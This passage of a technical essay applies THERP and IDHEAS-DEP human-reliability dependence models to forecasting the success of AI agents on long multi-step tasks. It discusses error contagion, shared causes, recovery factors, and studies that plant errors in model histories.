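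The forum argument would be right if the error probability varied by run instead of by task. Suppose an agent either understands a large program at the start or misunderstands it, and this determines whether its error probability is 0.2% or 2%. If the work were split into three pieces, each fresh agent would have to understand the program again, and all three would succeed only 11% of the time. Splitting would also be harmful if agents learned as they worked and lost that knowledge at each handover.

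If the hazard rate rises during a run, perhaps because the context fills up, splitting the run among several agents helps. If the rate rises steadily from zero to 1% per step over 300 steps, one agent succeeds about 22% of the time. Three fresh agents that take 100 steps each, with the rate starting again from zero for each agent, complete the whole task about 61% of the time. Mistakes in the handovers would reduce that advantage.

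When a long task is split into pieces, every piece has to succeed for the whole task to succeed. Khanal and colleagues make the opposite mistake to the one in the forum argument. They recommend splitting as the most effective way to improve reliability, and claim that the whole task would then succeed almost as often as one short piece. With four independent pieces at DeepSeek V3's short-task rate of 92.9%, the whole task would succeed about 74% of the time, which is worse than the 80% the model achieved on the longest tasks without splitting. The success rate for the whole task could approach 92.9% only if someone caught most of the failed pieces and had them redone.

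## Correcting for dependence with THERP's five levels

An operator who has just made an error may be more likely to make another, perhaps because he is flustered or misread a display that both steps rely on. THERP therefore adjusts each step's error probability based on the outcome of the previous step. The analyst picks one of five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the conditional error probability.

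### The equations

Let k be the basic error probability of the next step and s = 1 − k its basic success probability.

| Level of dependence | Chance of error after an error | Chance of success after a success |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | s |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | (1 + 19s)/20 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | (1 + 6s)/7 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | (1 + s)/2 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reduce the five failure equations to one. If a is the degree of dependence, the chance of an error after an error is:

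a + (1 − a)k

The five levels correspond to a = 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1. We can picture the step as copying the previous step's outcome with probability a and otherwise going wrong with its usual probability k. This also gives the success equations, so the chance of an error after a success is (1 − a)k.

If k is 1%, an error raises the next step's error probability to 6% at low dependence, 15% at moderate and 50.5% at high. A success lowers it only to 0.95%, 0.86% and 0.5%, respectively.

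### How Swain and Guttmann chose the spacing

Swain and Guttmann had no data for setting the value of *a*, so they looked for levels that gave believable answers for ordinary work in a power plant. They rejected several other schemes. The table shows the chance of an error on the second step after an error on the first under each scheme, when both steps have a basic error probability of 1%.

| Scheme | Low | Moderate | High |
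|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric means, from the Reactor Safety Study | none | 10% | 32% |
| Equal spacing on a logarithmic scale | 3% | 10% | 32% |
| Equal spacing on an ordinary scale | 26% | 51% | 75% |
| The scheme they adopted | 6% | 15% | 51% |

The Reactor Safety Study took the geometric mean of the joint failure probabilities under independence and complete dependence. Swain and Guttmann replaced this method because they wanted a low level of dependence, somewhat higher failure estimates and a model that was easier to understand. The method's logarithmic scale can include a low level, but they thought the joint probabilities it gave were unrealistically small. For two steps that each have their general error probability of 0.003, the chance of failing both would be 4 in 100,000 at low dependence on this scale.

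Equal spacing on an ordinary scale has the opposite problem. In the 1% example, moving from zero to low dependence would make a double failure 26 times as likely, which they considered much too large a jump. They settled on roughly 5%, 15% and 50% of the distance from k to certainty for low, moderate and high dependence. They put no level between high and complete dependence because that step at most doubles the joint probability.

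The handbook's draft calls these values interim. Yang and Park complain that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades without a documented technical basis. The complaint is fair, because the handbook defends the values as plausible rather than citing evidence for them. Yang and Park have begun to estimate the value of *a* from simulator data.

The adopted scheme also increases small error probabilities by a larger factor than large ones. Low dependence multiplies an error probability of 0.1% by 51, but one of 10% by only 1.45. Swain and Guttmann liked this property because they had little confidence in very low estimates of human error. That reason is weaker for an AI agent whose error probability is estimated from thousands of trials.

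### Choosing a level

The handbook offers guidelines for this choice but no fixed rules. Dependence is stronger between steps that an operator performs close together in time or space, and between steps that serve the same function. Two people's errors are more dependent if the people have similar status, training and responsibilities.

The operator's view of which actions belong together matters more than the engineer's. If he thinks of two switches as a pair and reaches for both at once, he will remember both or forget both, so errors of omission are completely dependent. But if one switch turns clockwise and the other anticlockwise, turning the first correctly doesn't guarantee that he will turn the second correctly, so the analyst needs a lower level of dependence for errors of commission.

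Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels with a tax return:

| Situation | Dependence between the errors |
|---|---|
| A firm fills in the return from a customer's wrong but believable records | complete |
| A man checks his own arithmetic at once, in the same way as before | high |
| He checks it at once, but adds the columns upwards instead of downwards | low |
| He redoes the arithmetic a day later without looking at the first attempt | zero |
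| He rereads an ambiguous instruction a day later | high or complete |

If someone checks a sum by adding the column upwards instead of downwards, the two attempts are still somewhat dependent, because he may mistake a badly written 3 for an 8 both times. Waiting a day makes him forget the arithmetic, but he keeps the habits that led him to misread the instruction. Similarly, an AI agent that checks its work in a fresh session no longer has the first attempt in its context, but it will probably misread an ambiguous prompt in the same way again.

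Swain and Guttmann usually assume zero dependence between the steps of a written procedure, provided the operator has started the task and is using the instructions. THERP's default forecast for a long written procedure is therefore the product of the steps' success probabilities, as in a series system. The exception is an operator who forgets to start and so omits every step.

When an analyst can't decide between two levels, the handbook advises using the higher one. This is cautious if one success is enough, because it raises the estimated probability that every step fails. It is optimistic if every step must succeed, as the handbook points out, so a forecaster who wants a cautious estimate for a long series of steps should choose the lower level.

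Some cases fit none of the levels, so the analyst has to estimate the conditional probabilities directly. In the handbook's example, a technician sets up test equipment incorrectly 1% of the time and uses it to calibrate three instruments, all of which seem to need adjusting. He adjusts the first without suspicion. When the second seems to need adjusting too, he rechecks his equipment 90% of the time. If he doesn't, he adjusts the third as well. The chance that he miscalibrates all three is 0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1, or 0.1%.

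A finer version of the analysis assumes that half the faulty set-ups require surprisingly large adjustments. In those cases, the technician becomes suspicious at the first instrument 90% of the time and, if not, at the second 99% of the time. The total falls to about 0.05%, nearly all of it from set-ups that require small adjustments. A fixed level of dependence could not represent how the technician becomes more likely to suspect a fault with each large adjustment.

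### Three steps worked through

The handbook's worked example has three steps with basic error probabilities of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005. Dependence is low between steps 1 and 2 and high between steps 2 and 3.

| Step | Basic error probability | After the previous step went right | After the previous step went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | | |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.285% | 5.285% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.25% | 50.25% |

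All three steps fail with probability 0.001 × 0.05285 × 0.5025, or about 2.7 in 100,000. Independence would give 1.5 in 100 million, so dependence makes this outcome about 1,800 times as likely. The chance of at least one error is 1 − (0.999 × 0.99715 × 0.9975), or 0.0063, compared with 0.0090 under independence.

In a system with both series and parallel parts, dependence can push the failure probability either way. The handbook's case has two valves in parallel followed by a third in series. Each valve has a 0.1% chance of a mechanical fault, and an operator forgets each one 1% of the time. High dependence between his errors raises the system's failure probability from 1.1% to 1.4%, mainly because he is now more likely to forget both parallel valves. If he forgets the third valve 5% of the time, high dependence lowers the failure probability from 5.1% to about 3.3%. (The handbook prints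 3.8%, because its table rounds a success probability of 97.5% down to 97%.)

The order of the steps matters too. If three steps have basic error probabilities of 5%, 1% and 0.1%, in that order, the chance of at least one error under high dependence is 5.5%. In the reverse order it is 3.1%. Under independence it is 6.0% in either order.

THERP's equations change a step's overall error rate when neighbouring steps have different basic probabilities. If these are k₁ and k₂, and the first step fails at the rate k₁, the second step's overall error rate is ak₁ + (1 − a)k₂. The equations therefore overstate the error rate of a reliable step that follows an unreliable one, and understate it in the reverse case.

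Herberger and Boring (2016) showed in *Human Failure Event Dependence* that THERP's equations agree with Bayes' law only if the two basic probabilities are equal. (Their formulas label the joint probability as a conditional one, but the result still holds once this is corrected.) In their example, the first event has a probability of 70% and the second 4%. If the second happens only 4% of the time overall, its probability given the first is at most 0.04/0.7, or 5.7%, but even THERP's low dependence level gives 8.8%.

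### A long procedure as a Markov chain

This problem disappears when all the steps have the same basic error probability. THERP's model is then a Markov chain with two states, "error" and "no error", where the chance of each next state depends only on the present one.

The error rate stays at k throughout, because:

k[a + (1 − a)k] + (1 − k)(1 − a)k = k

Two neighbouring steps both fail with probability k[a + (1 − a)k], which is ak(1 − k) more than the k² expected if they were independent. Dividing this excess by k(1 − k), the variance of one step's outcome, gives the correlation between neighbouring steps. This correlation equals a, the degree of dependence.

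For an error-free run, the first step must go right, with probability 1 − k. Each of the other n − 1 steps then follows a success, so it goes right with probability 1 − (1 − a)k. The all-correct probability is:

(1 − k)(1 − (1 − a)k)^(n − 1)

For 100 steps with k = 1%, this gives:

| Level | a | All-correct probability | Average number of errors in runs that have any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 37% | 1.6 |
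| Low | 0.05 | 38% | 1.6 |
| Moderate | 0.14 | 42% | 1.7 |
| High | 0.5 | 60% | 2.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 99% | 100 |

Runs average one error each at every level of dependence. Dependence concentrates the same number of errors in fewer runs, so more runs have none.

Dependence has a modest effect at every level short of complete dependence. For a given success requirement, it multiplies the reachable length by about 1/(1 − a). Even high dependence, a drastic assumption under which half of all errors lead directly to another, only extends the 50% length from 68 steps to 137. Success still falls exponentially with length, because the hazard rate is (1 − a)k at every step after the first.

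THERP omits negative dependence, in which an error on one step makes an error on the next less likely. Swain and Guttmann knew that people often take more care after a slip but thought such cases were relatively rare in power plants. Herberger and Boring want analysts to include them. The omission hardly affects this calculation for neighbouring steps. Even if no error were immediately followed by another, the probability of getting every step right would fall only from 36.6% to 36.2%.

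The assumption that only the preceding step matters is a more serious weakness. If step 2 failed, THERP gives step 3 the same error probability whether step 1 succeeded or failed. Swain and Guttmann admitted that this wasn't entirely valid, but thought that weighting earlier steps would add pointless precision when the basic probabilities were so uncertain. In the chain, the correlation between steps d places apart is a^d, so even at high dependence it is close to zero after ten steps.

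Differences in difficulty between tasks don't fade in this way. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard tasks, the correlation between any two steps is only about 0.007, much weaker than THERP's low level, but it is as strong between steps 1 and 100 as between neighbours. A Markov chain with the same correlation between neighbours gives a 33% chance of getting all 100 steps right, close to the pooled forecast, but the true chance is 48%. A forecaster who measures how often one error immediately follows another and then applies THERP's equation could underestimate success in the same way.

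### Shared causes and contagious errors

Swain and Guttmann describe two ways for errors to become dependent. Several steps may share a cause of error, such as stress or a lack of skill, or one error may directly affect a later step, for instance by making it harder or by alarming the operator. They considered the distinction "not very useful" in practice and covered both with a single choice of dependence level.

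That is reasonable for two valves in parallel, where the analyst needs only the chance that an operator forgets both, but it doesn't work for a long series of steps. A common cause that clusters errors without changing their average rate raises the probability that every step is correct, whereas contagion, in which an error raises the error rate of later steps, can't change that probability.

An appendix to the handbook by R. G. Easterling, a statistician at Sandia, keeps the two apart. If Cᵢ are the possible conditions, such as an easy or a hard task, the chance of failing both of two steps is:

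Σ P(Cᵢ) × P(first fails, given Cᵢ) × P(second fails, given Cᵢ and that the first failed)

Easterling suggests estimating direct dependence by multiplying the odds of the second error, and uses a factor of 100 as an example. For the mixture of easy and hard tasks, the results for two steps are:

| Assumption | Chance that both fail | Chance that both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps at the average rate of 1.1% | 0.012% | 97.81% |
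| Difficulty shared within a task | 0.020% | 97.82% |
| Shared difficulty, and an error multiplies the odds of the next by 100 | 0.69% | 97.82% |

The direct effect makes a double failure 34 times as likely but does not change the chance of a double success. For any number of steps, the chance that all succeed stays the same, because it is the product of each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded.

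Contagion can still make a forecast badly wrong by inflating the measured error rate. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps until its first error and on 20% of steps after that. It still has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. But its 100-step runs contain an average of eight errors, so a forecaster who pools all the steps in the logs will measure an error rate of about 8% and predict a 0.03% chance of an error-free run.

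The forecaster can use the hazard rate of a first error at each position in the run, which is the probability of an error there given that every earlier step was correct. Subtracting each rate from one and multiplying the results gives the exact probability that every step is correct, whatever the pattern of dependence. Applying THERP's success equation as well would count the dependence twice.

Contagion does affect the chance of success when a job can tolerate some errors. Suppose a job succeeds if the agent makes at most two errors in 100 steps. If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, the job succeeds 92% of the time. If the first error raises that chance to 20% for the remaining steps, the job succeeds only 41% of the time. Contagion also matters when an agent can repair its mistakes, because one mistake may lead to others before the agent notices it.

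### Whether correlation makes long tasks worse

Khanal and colleagues blamed positive correlation between errors for the fast decline they reported in *Beyond pass@1*. In THERP's model, with a fixed average error rate, such correlation has the opposite effect, and its benefit grows exponentially with length. With k = 1% and high dependence, the all-correct probability is 1.6 times the independent value at 100 steps and about 150 times at 1,000 steps. (It is still only 0.7% at 1,000 steps.)

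A weaker version of the claim could be true. An agent might leave small flaws, such as a misleading variable name or an incorrect note, that don't make the task fail by themselves but make later errors more likely. As they accumulate, the hazard rate rises and success can fall faster than exponentially. This happens because the error rate rises, not merely because the flaws and later errors are positively correlated. Evidence that errors occur together wouldn't show this, because a mix of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. The forecaster would need to show that a step fails more often after a flaw than in the same task without one.

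### IDHEAS-DEP

In *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events*, Hamza describes progress since THERP's dependence model as slow. He writes that current methods generally either use a scale of levels, as THERP does, or link failures through Bayesian networks, diagrams of causes and effects with a conditional probability at each point. A network can give many steps the same cause, so it can represent a dependence that lasts for a whole task.

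The NRC's main alternative to THERP's levels is IDHEAS-DEP, which works with the IDHEAS-ECA method. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021) tell the analyst to work out how the failure of one action would change the context of the next. These actions are larger than most of THERP's steps. The analyst considers them in pairs, normally only when both failures belong to the same accident sequence and no relevant successful action comes between them.

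The analyst starts by checking whether the two actions share systems, a location, people or procedures, and whether they are close in time. This may be enough to show that they are independent, or that the first failure makes the second certain. Otherwise, the analyst looks for three types of dependence:

| Type | What the first failure does | Possible example for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential | Changes the situation, for example by leaving less time or creating extra work | A bad database change leaves records that the next program can't read |
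| Cognitive | Reflects a misunderstanding that also affects the second action | The agent has misunderstood the request and plans both steps accordingly |
| Resource-sharing | Uses up something that the second action needs | Failed attempts consume most of the token budget |

For a quick estimate, the analyst rates the effect of each relevant factor as low, medium or high. Each rating has a probability, and the analyst combines these with the second action's own error probability as if each were a separate way to fail. In an invented example, the second action has an error probability of 1%, and two factors have probabilities of 5% and 10%. The action then fails with probability 1 − (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90), or 15.4%.

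This is THERP's failure equation in another form. The two factors together have a probability of 1 − (0.95 × 0.90), or 14.5%, and substituting that for *a* gives the same 15.4%. The result is close to THERP's moderate dependence, but the analyst can trace it to the two factors. In the detailed version, the analyst recalculates the second action's error probability with IDHEAS-ECA, using the conditions that the first failure would create.

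IDHEAS-DEP has no counterpart to THERP's success equations. Kichline and colleagues say that current practice gives no credit for earlier successes when estimating the chance of a later failure. Under IDHEAS-DEP, the probability of completing 100 steps in series without error at k = 1% therefore stays at 37% however strong the dependence, while THERP's high level gives 60%. The 37% figure is right if k already describes steps that follow only successes, and the 60% figure is right if k is an average over all steps and errors follow THERP's chain.

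For an AI agent, identifying the type of dependence also helps in choosing a remedy. A larger token budget can prevent a failed step from leaving too few tokens for the next one, and restoring a saved copy of the database can undo a bad change. Neither will help an agent that has misunderstood the request, because it will carry the same misunderstanding into the next step.

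## Measuring dependence between an AI system's errors

A forecaster can estimate the dependence between an AI agent's errors from error counts instead of picking one of THERP's five levels. Counting the errors is easy, but it is much harder to tell whether one error led to another or both had a common cause, and the forecast for a long procedure depends on which it was.

### Yang and Park's estimator

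Yang and Park use trials in which different people perform the same two actions. Let w be the number of trials in which the first action fails, m the number in which both fail, and k the basic error probability of the second action. After a first failure, the second action fails in a fraction m/w of trials. Setting this equal to THERP's a + (1 − a)k and solving for a gives:

a = (m − wk) / (w(1 − k))

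The numerator is the number of double failures beyond the wk expected under independence, and the denominator is the largest possible value of this excess. If m/w is below k, the formula gives a negative number, which Yang and Park replace with zero.

The formula was tested on students because professional operators made too few errors on the simplified simulator. The students used a written procedure to raise a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. In eight example pairs of actions, the estimates of *a* ranged from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level of 14%.

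These estimates rest on only 12 to 16 trials per pair, with one or two double failures in each. One of the 100% estimates comes from the only student who failed the first action, who also failed the second. Its 95% interval runs from about 3% to 100%. The 20% estimate comes from one double failure among five first failures, and its interval runs from about 1% to 72%. The data therefore can't show that dependence differs between these pairs. The average of the eight estimates may also be higher than is typical, because every pair had at least one double failure, and a pair with none would get an estimate of zero.

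The choice of k is also doubtful. Yang and Park assumed that every error rate in the experiment already included some dependence on earlier actions, so they used SPAR-H's nominal value of 0.001 instead. But the students failed one of these actions in a third of trials. When k is set so far below the real error rate, nearly every failure of the second action in a pair is counted as dependence. Replacing 0.001 with one third lowers the estimate of a from 53% to 30% for one pair that ends with this action.

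Yang and Park also looked for conditions that affect dependence. In a preliminary regression, a was 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different areas of the display. It was 28 points higher when the actions involved different kinds of mental work, perhaps because a diagnosis and the action that follows it are one continuous job.

### Applying the formula to agent logs

A forecaster can run an agent hundreds of times on the same task, so small samples are less of a problem. In this invented example, reviewers marked two neighbouring steps in 400 runs of one task.

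| | Step 2 wrong | Step 2 right | Error rate on step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 wrong | 13 | 27 | 32.5% |
| Step 1 right | 27 | 333 | 7.5% |

Here w is 40 and m is 13. The agent gets step 2 wrong in 40 of the 400 runs, so k is 0.1, and a is (13 − 4)/(40 × 0.9), or 0.25. Using 0.001 for k would have given an a of 0.32.

A simpler way to calculate a in THERP's model is to subtract the error rate after a success from the error rate after an error. In the table, this gives the same answer, 32.5% − 7.5% = 25 percentage points. Subtracting doesn't require a separate value for k, so it is the better method when the two steps have different error rates.

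Even with 400 runs, the 95% interval for a is roughly 0.10 to 0.40, because only 40 runs contain an error at step 1. If the agent made that error 1% of the time, the forecaster would need about 4,000 runs to see it 40 times. Pooling steps from many different tasks provides more data, but it can make errors look dependent when they aren't.

### Hard tasks make errors cluster

Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps in easy tasks and 40% of steps in hard ones, and no error changes the chance of another. A forecaster pools equal numbers of steps from both kinds of task.

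| Tasks | Error rate after an error | Error rate after a correct step | Estimate of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Hard | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Pooled | 39% | 16% | 0.23 |

The pooled estimate is well above THERP's moderate level, even though one error has no effect on the next. Nearly all the errors come from hard tasks, so a step that follows an error is probably in a hard task too.

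The remedy is to compare runs of the same task by the same model. The forecaster counts m and w and estimates k for each task, then divides the sum of m − wk over all tasks by the sum of w(1 − k). In the example, the result is zero. The method needs many runs per task because an estimate of k from three or four runs is mostly noise.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters for real agents. It studies programs that watch an agent's run and predict whether it will fail. Researchers usually score these programs by AUROC, the chance that a failed run gets a higher risk score than a successful one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

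In one example, an agent solved one programming task in nine of ten runs and another in one of ten. A predictor that scores each run by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.9 over the 20 runs. Among runs of the same task, its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives them all the same score.

The same thing happened in about 80,000 runs by three Llama 3 models. A predictor based only on how often the model failed on the task in its other runs had an AUROC of 0.945. A predictor based on the first five turns of the run scored 0.69 across all runs, but only 0.54 when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared runs of the same task by the same model. With the first 20 turns, it scored 0.65. In about 67,000 runs by a larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the turn-based predictor was still at chance after 20 turns.

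This is some evidence against the idea that an early mistake usually sends a run into a spiral of further mistakes. If it did, the first few turns should separate failed runs from successful ones better than this. But the predictors rely on signs such as error messages, repetition and the length of the agent's outputs, so they could easily miss a silent error that ruins the run much later. (Simple predictors that read the model's internal activity were also weak early on.)

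Comparing runs of the same task doesn't remove every common cause. If an agent misreads the instructions in one run out of five, errors will cluster in that run even if no error causes another.

### Evidence from Toolathlon and SWE-agent

Wilson Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, compared tool calls within the same run. He used Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models each tried 108 tasks three times with tools such as calendars, spreadsheets and databases. For each task, he defined the usual path as the tools that appear in more than half of successful runs, and called any other tool off-path.

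An off-path call raised the chance that the next call was off-path by 22.7 percentage points (95% interval 20.2 to 25.2). The estimate uses 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls, all from cases where the same model had both succeeded and failed on the same task. Since a is this difference expressed as a proportion, a = 0.23, which is between THERP's moderate level (0.14) and its high level (0.5).

Lee adjusted for each run's own average, so neither a hard task nor a run that went badly throughout can explain the result. With only about 20 calls per run, this adjustment probably lowers the estimate by a few points. Differences between parts of a run could still explain the result. For example, if one part of a task takes four calls in a row to an unusual tool, it will look as if each of those calls caused the next.

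An off-path call also isn't necessarily an error. The effect was 20.7 points in runs that succeeded and 24.7 in runs that failed, so most of it is present even when the run succeeds. Lee argues that leaving the path causes failure, since runs of the same task differ only through random sampling. That seems too strong, because a random misreading at the start could lead an agent both to use unusual tools and to fail. He concedes that some unobserved difference between runs might be responsible, and proposes an experiment that would branch runs partway through and steer one copy back to the usual path.

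His timing results fit those of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues. Successful and failed runs didn't detectably differ in how closely they followed the usual path until about three quarters of the way through.

*SWE-agent* (2024) reports older figures for an agent that fixes software bugs. With GPT-4 Turbo, 90.5% of the agent's attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did so after one failed edit. If both figures cover the same edits, about 22% of first tries must have failed, because 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.572 is roughly 0.905.

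The drop from 90.5% to 57.2% doesn't show that failing made the agent worse, because a failed first try is also a sign that the edit was hard. The figures also don't convert into a value of a, because they measure eventual success after any number of tries rather than success on the next step.

### Sinha and colleagues' experiment

An experimenter can test whether errors cause more errors by inserting them into a model's history and checking whether it then makes more. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) did this with a simple task that required no knowledge or planning.

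Each model received a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to a set of five-letter English words. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. A turn counted as correct if the model had changed the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong, so one slip didn't make every later turn count as an error.

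All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, had made at least one mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, so the hazard rate wasn't constant.

The models might have done worse because the context was getting longer or because it contained their own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

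Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history was entirely correct, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more wrong answers, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest it arises because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

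Larger models handled long histories better, but not earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still dropped as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whatever share of their earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. The training may have led the models to produce correct answers instead of plausible continuations, or the models may not have used their old answers because the set-up deleted their earlier reasoning. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it did not refer back to previous answers.

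Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step didn't solve the problem. Asking models to check their totals at every turn helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner. Showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns worked much better, though this is possible only because the task needs nothing earlier than the last total.

The experiment can show cause because the researchers decided which answers would be wrong. The task, turn and approximate context length were the same in every condition, and only the errors differed. In an ordinary log, runs with errors at turn 50 may differ from the others in many ways that also affect turn 51.

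The result is strong evidence that self-conditioning exists, but a poor guide to its size in real work, because looking up numbers and adding them involves no choice of action and gives a model no sign that its total is wrong. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated records of failed agent runs on more realistic tasks. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores described in text) resembled self-conditioning. These judgements are subjective, and the failed runs were not compared with successful ones.

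Planted errors can also differ from a model's own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct planted errors and found that the skill carried over poorly to errors the models made themselves. The models often repeated their own errors even after detecting them. A forecaster who plants errors should therefore take them from the agent's other runs instead of making them up.

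### Later experiments

The 2026 experiments use different set-ups, and only some involve recent models. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested an older model, Qwen3-8B without thinking, on a ledger of 400 records. Each answer had to include a count of the records so far, and the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of the model's earlier answers so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. When every later message included the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

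Serval's result shows how much the value of a depends on what the forecaster calls an error. The model kept adding 1 correctly, so by Sinha and colleagues' scoring it made no new errors and a would be 0. If each count has to be right, every step after the planted error fails and a is 1. The right definition depends on the job. If the user needs every reported number to be correct, a wrong count that persists is a series of failures, though a single correction can end the series.

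*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) planted one error in the written reasoning of models that had answered a question correctly, then had them continue from that point. According to an AI judge, 45% of the continuations reached the right answer without mentioning the error, 27% corrected it, and 28% ended with a wrong answer. If the models would almost always have answered correctly without the planted error, the dependence between that step and the final answer is about 0.28.

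*Pigeonholing* (2026) has some evidence of dependence between errors in Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model released in 2026. It compared models' accuracy on problems in a clean context with their accuracy after two wrong answers of their own. If the wrong answers had no effect, problems that a model solved reliably in a clean context should have stayed easy. The rank correlation between the two accuracies was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. So earlier errors changed which problems Claude Sonnet 4.6 could solve, but the correlation doesn't show how far its accuracy fell.

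Very small models can react badly even to errors reported by the software. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured how much probability a model gives to repeating a tool call that has just failed, compared with other possible actions. For SmolLM2-360M (360 million parameters), this probability rose from 9% before the failure to 86% after it. When the model was free to write its most likely action, it repeated the exact call only 10% of the time. Models of this size are far weaker than the agents used for long procedures.

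In all these experiments the error exists only in text. Agents also change files and databases, where an error remains even if it is deleted from the conversation. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) took 319 runs by Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, each stopped two thirds of the way through, after the agent had saved a wrong value. Two other models then continued each run from four versions of its history, for 2,552 continuations in total. Removing the error from the history hurt when the saved value was still wrong. An agent that can't see that it saved a wrong value has less reason to go back and fix it.

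To measure contagion in an agent, a forecaster can combine these designs by saving the state of a run just after a real error, making a second copy in which both the history and the files are correct, and continuing from each copy many times. If the next step fails in 24 of 200 continuations with the error and 8 of 200 without it, then a is 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08, with a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 0.13. The forecaster has to repeat this for many different errors, because a wrong file name and a wrong assumption about the user's goal may have very different effects.

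### Errors that last longer than one step

In THERP's equations, each step depends only on the preceding one, so the influence of an error fades quickly. This doesn't suit a language model, which rereads its earlier outputs at every step while they stay in the context. In Serval's experiment, the wrong count lasted at least 16 steps in every run. THERP's chain would leave a correlation of only 0.19 after 16 steps, even with a = 0.9.

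*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how this happens in practice: an agent stores a wrong table, a bad code edit or a mistaken diagnosis early on, then treats it as correct in later steps. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that the agents kept and reused wrong information in 74 of them. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure came a median of 67% of the run later.

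Wang and colleagues used an AI model to annotate the runs, and nobody has yet measured its agreement with human annotators across the full set of labels. In 59% of the runs with a human label for the decisive mistake, the model placed the start of the fault within one step of that label. The sample also contains only failed runs, so it leaves out errors that agents quickly repaired or that did no harm.

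A lasting effect can matter a great deal even if a is small. Suppose a job can tolerate one error in 100 steps, and an agent errs on 1% of steps when its context contains no errors.

| Effect of an error on later steps | Chance of at most one error |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Raises the error rate to 3% for the next step only | 73% |
| Raises the error rate to 3% for the rest of the run | 53% |

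In both cases where errors have an effect, Yang and Park's formula would put a at about 0.02 or less, which is under half of THERP's value for low dependence. An analyst would probably round that down to independence. Rounding down would be harmless if the effect lasted one step, but would make the forecast far too optimistic if the effect lasted the whole run.

To measure how long the effect lasts, the forecaster can continue the paired copies for 50 steps instead of one and compare their error rates at each step after the original error. If the difference disappears after a step or two, THERP's form is good enough. If it persists, the forecast should use one error rate for steps with a clean context and another for steps with an uncorrected error in the context.

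## Giving credit for errors that are noticed and repaired

An operator who turns the wrong switch, sees the mistake and turns it back has made an error, but it does no harm to the plant. THERP allows for such cases by multiplying each error probability by a recovery factor, which is the chance that nobody notices and corrects the error before it does harm.

### Recovery factors in THERP

Swain and Guttmann give the example of a backup diesel generator that a technician takes out of service every Monday for a test. He forgets to put it back in service 1% of the time. An inspector checks immediately afterwards and misses the mistake 10% of the time, so the generator stays out of service after one test in 1,000 (0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001).

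If nobody looks again until the next Monday, the generator is off for all 168 hours of that week, and the chance that it is unavailable at any given moment is 0.001. Suppose someone also checks 96 hours after the test and misses the mistake 5% of the time. Swain and Guttmann calculate an average outage of 96 + (0.05 × 168) = 104.4 hours, which lowers the unavailability to 0.001 × 104.4/168, or about 0.0006. (Their formula counts the first 96 hours twice when the later check fails. The average should be 96 + (0.05 × 72) = 99.6 hours, but the unavailability still rounds to 0.0006.)

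The later check finds 95% of the faults that reach it but removes only about 40% of the unavailability, because by then the generator has been off for four days. An equally good check 24 hours after the test would remove about 80%.

An agent's mistake can also keep doing damage until someone fixes it. If an agent enters a wrong tax rate in a program that sends invoices every hour, the forecaster needs to know whether and how soon someone will notice. For a report the user reads once, it matters only whether the agent fixes the mistake before delivering the report.

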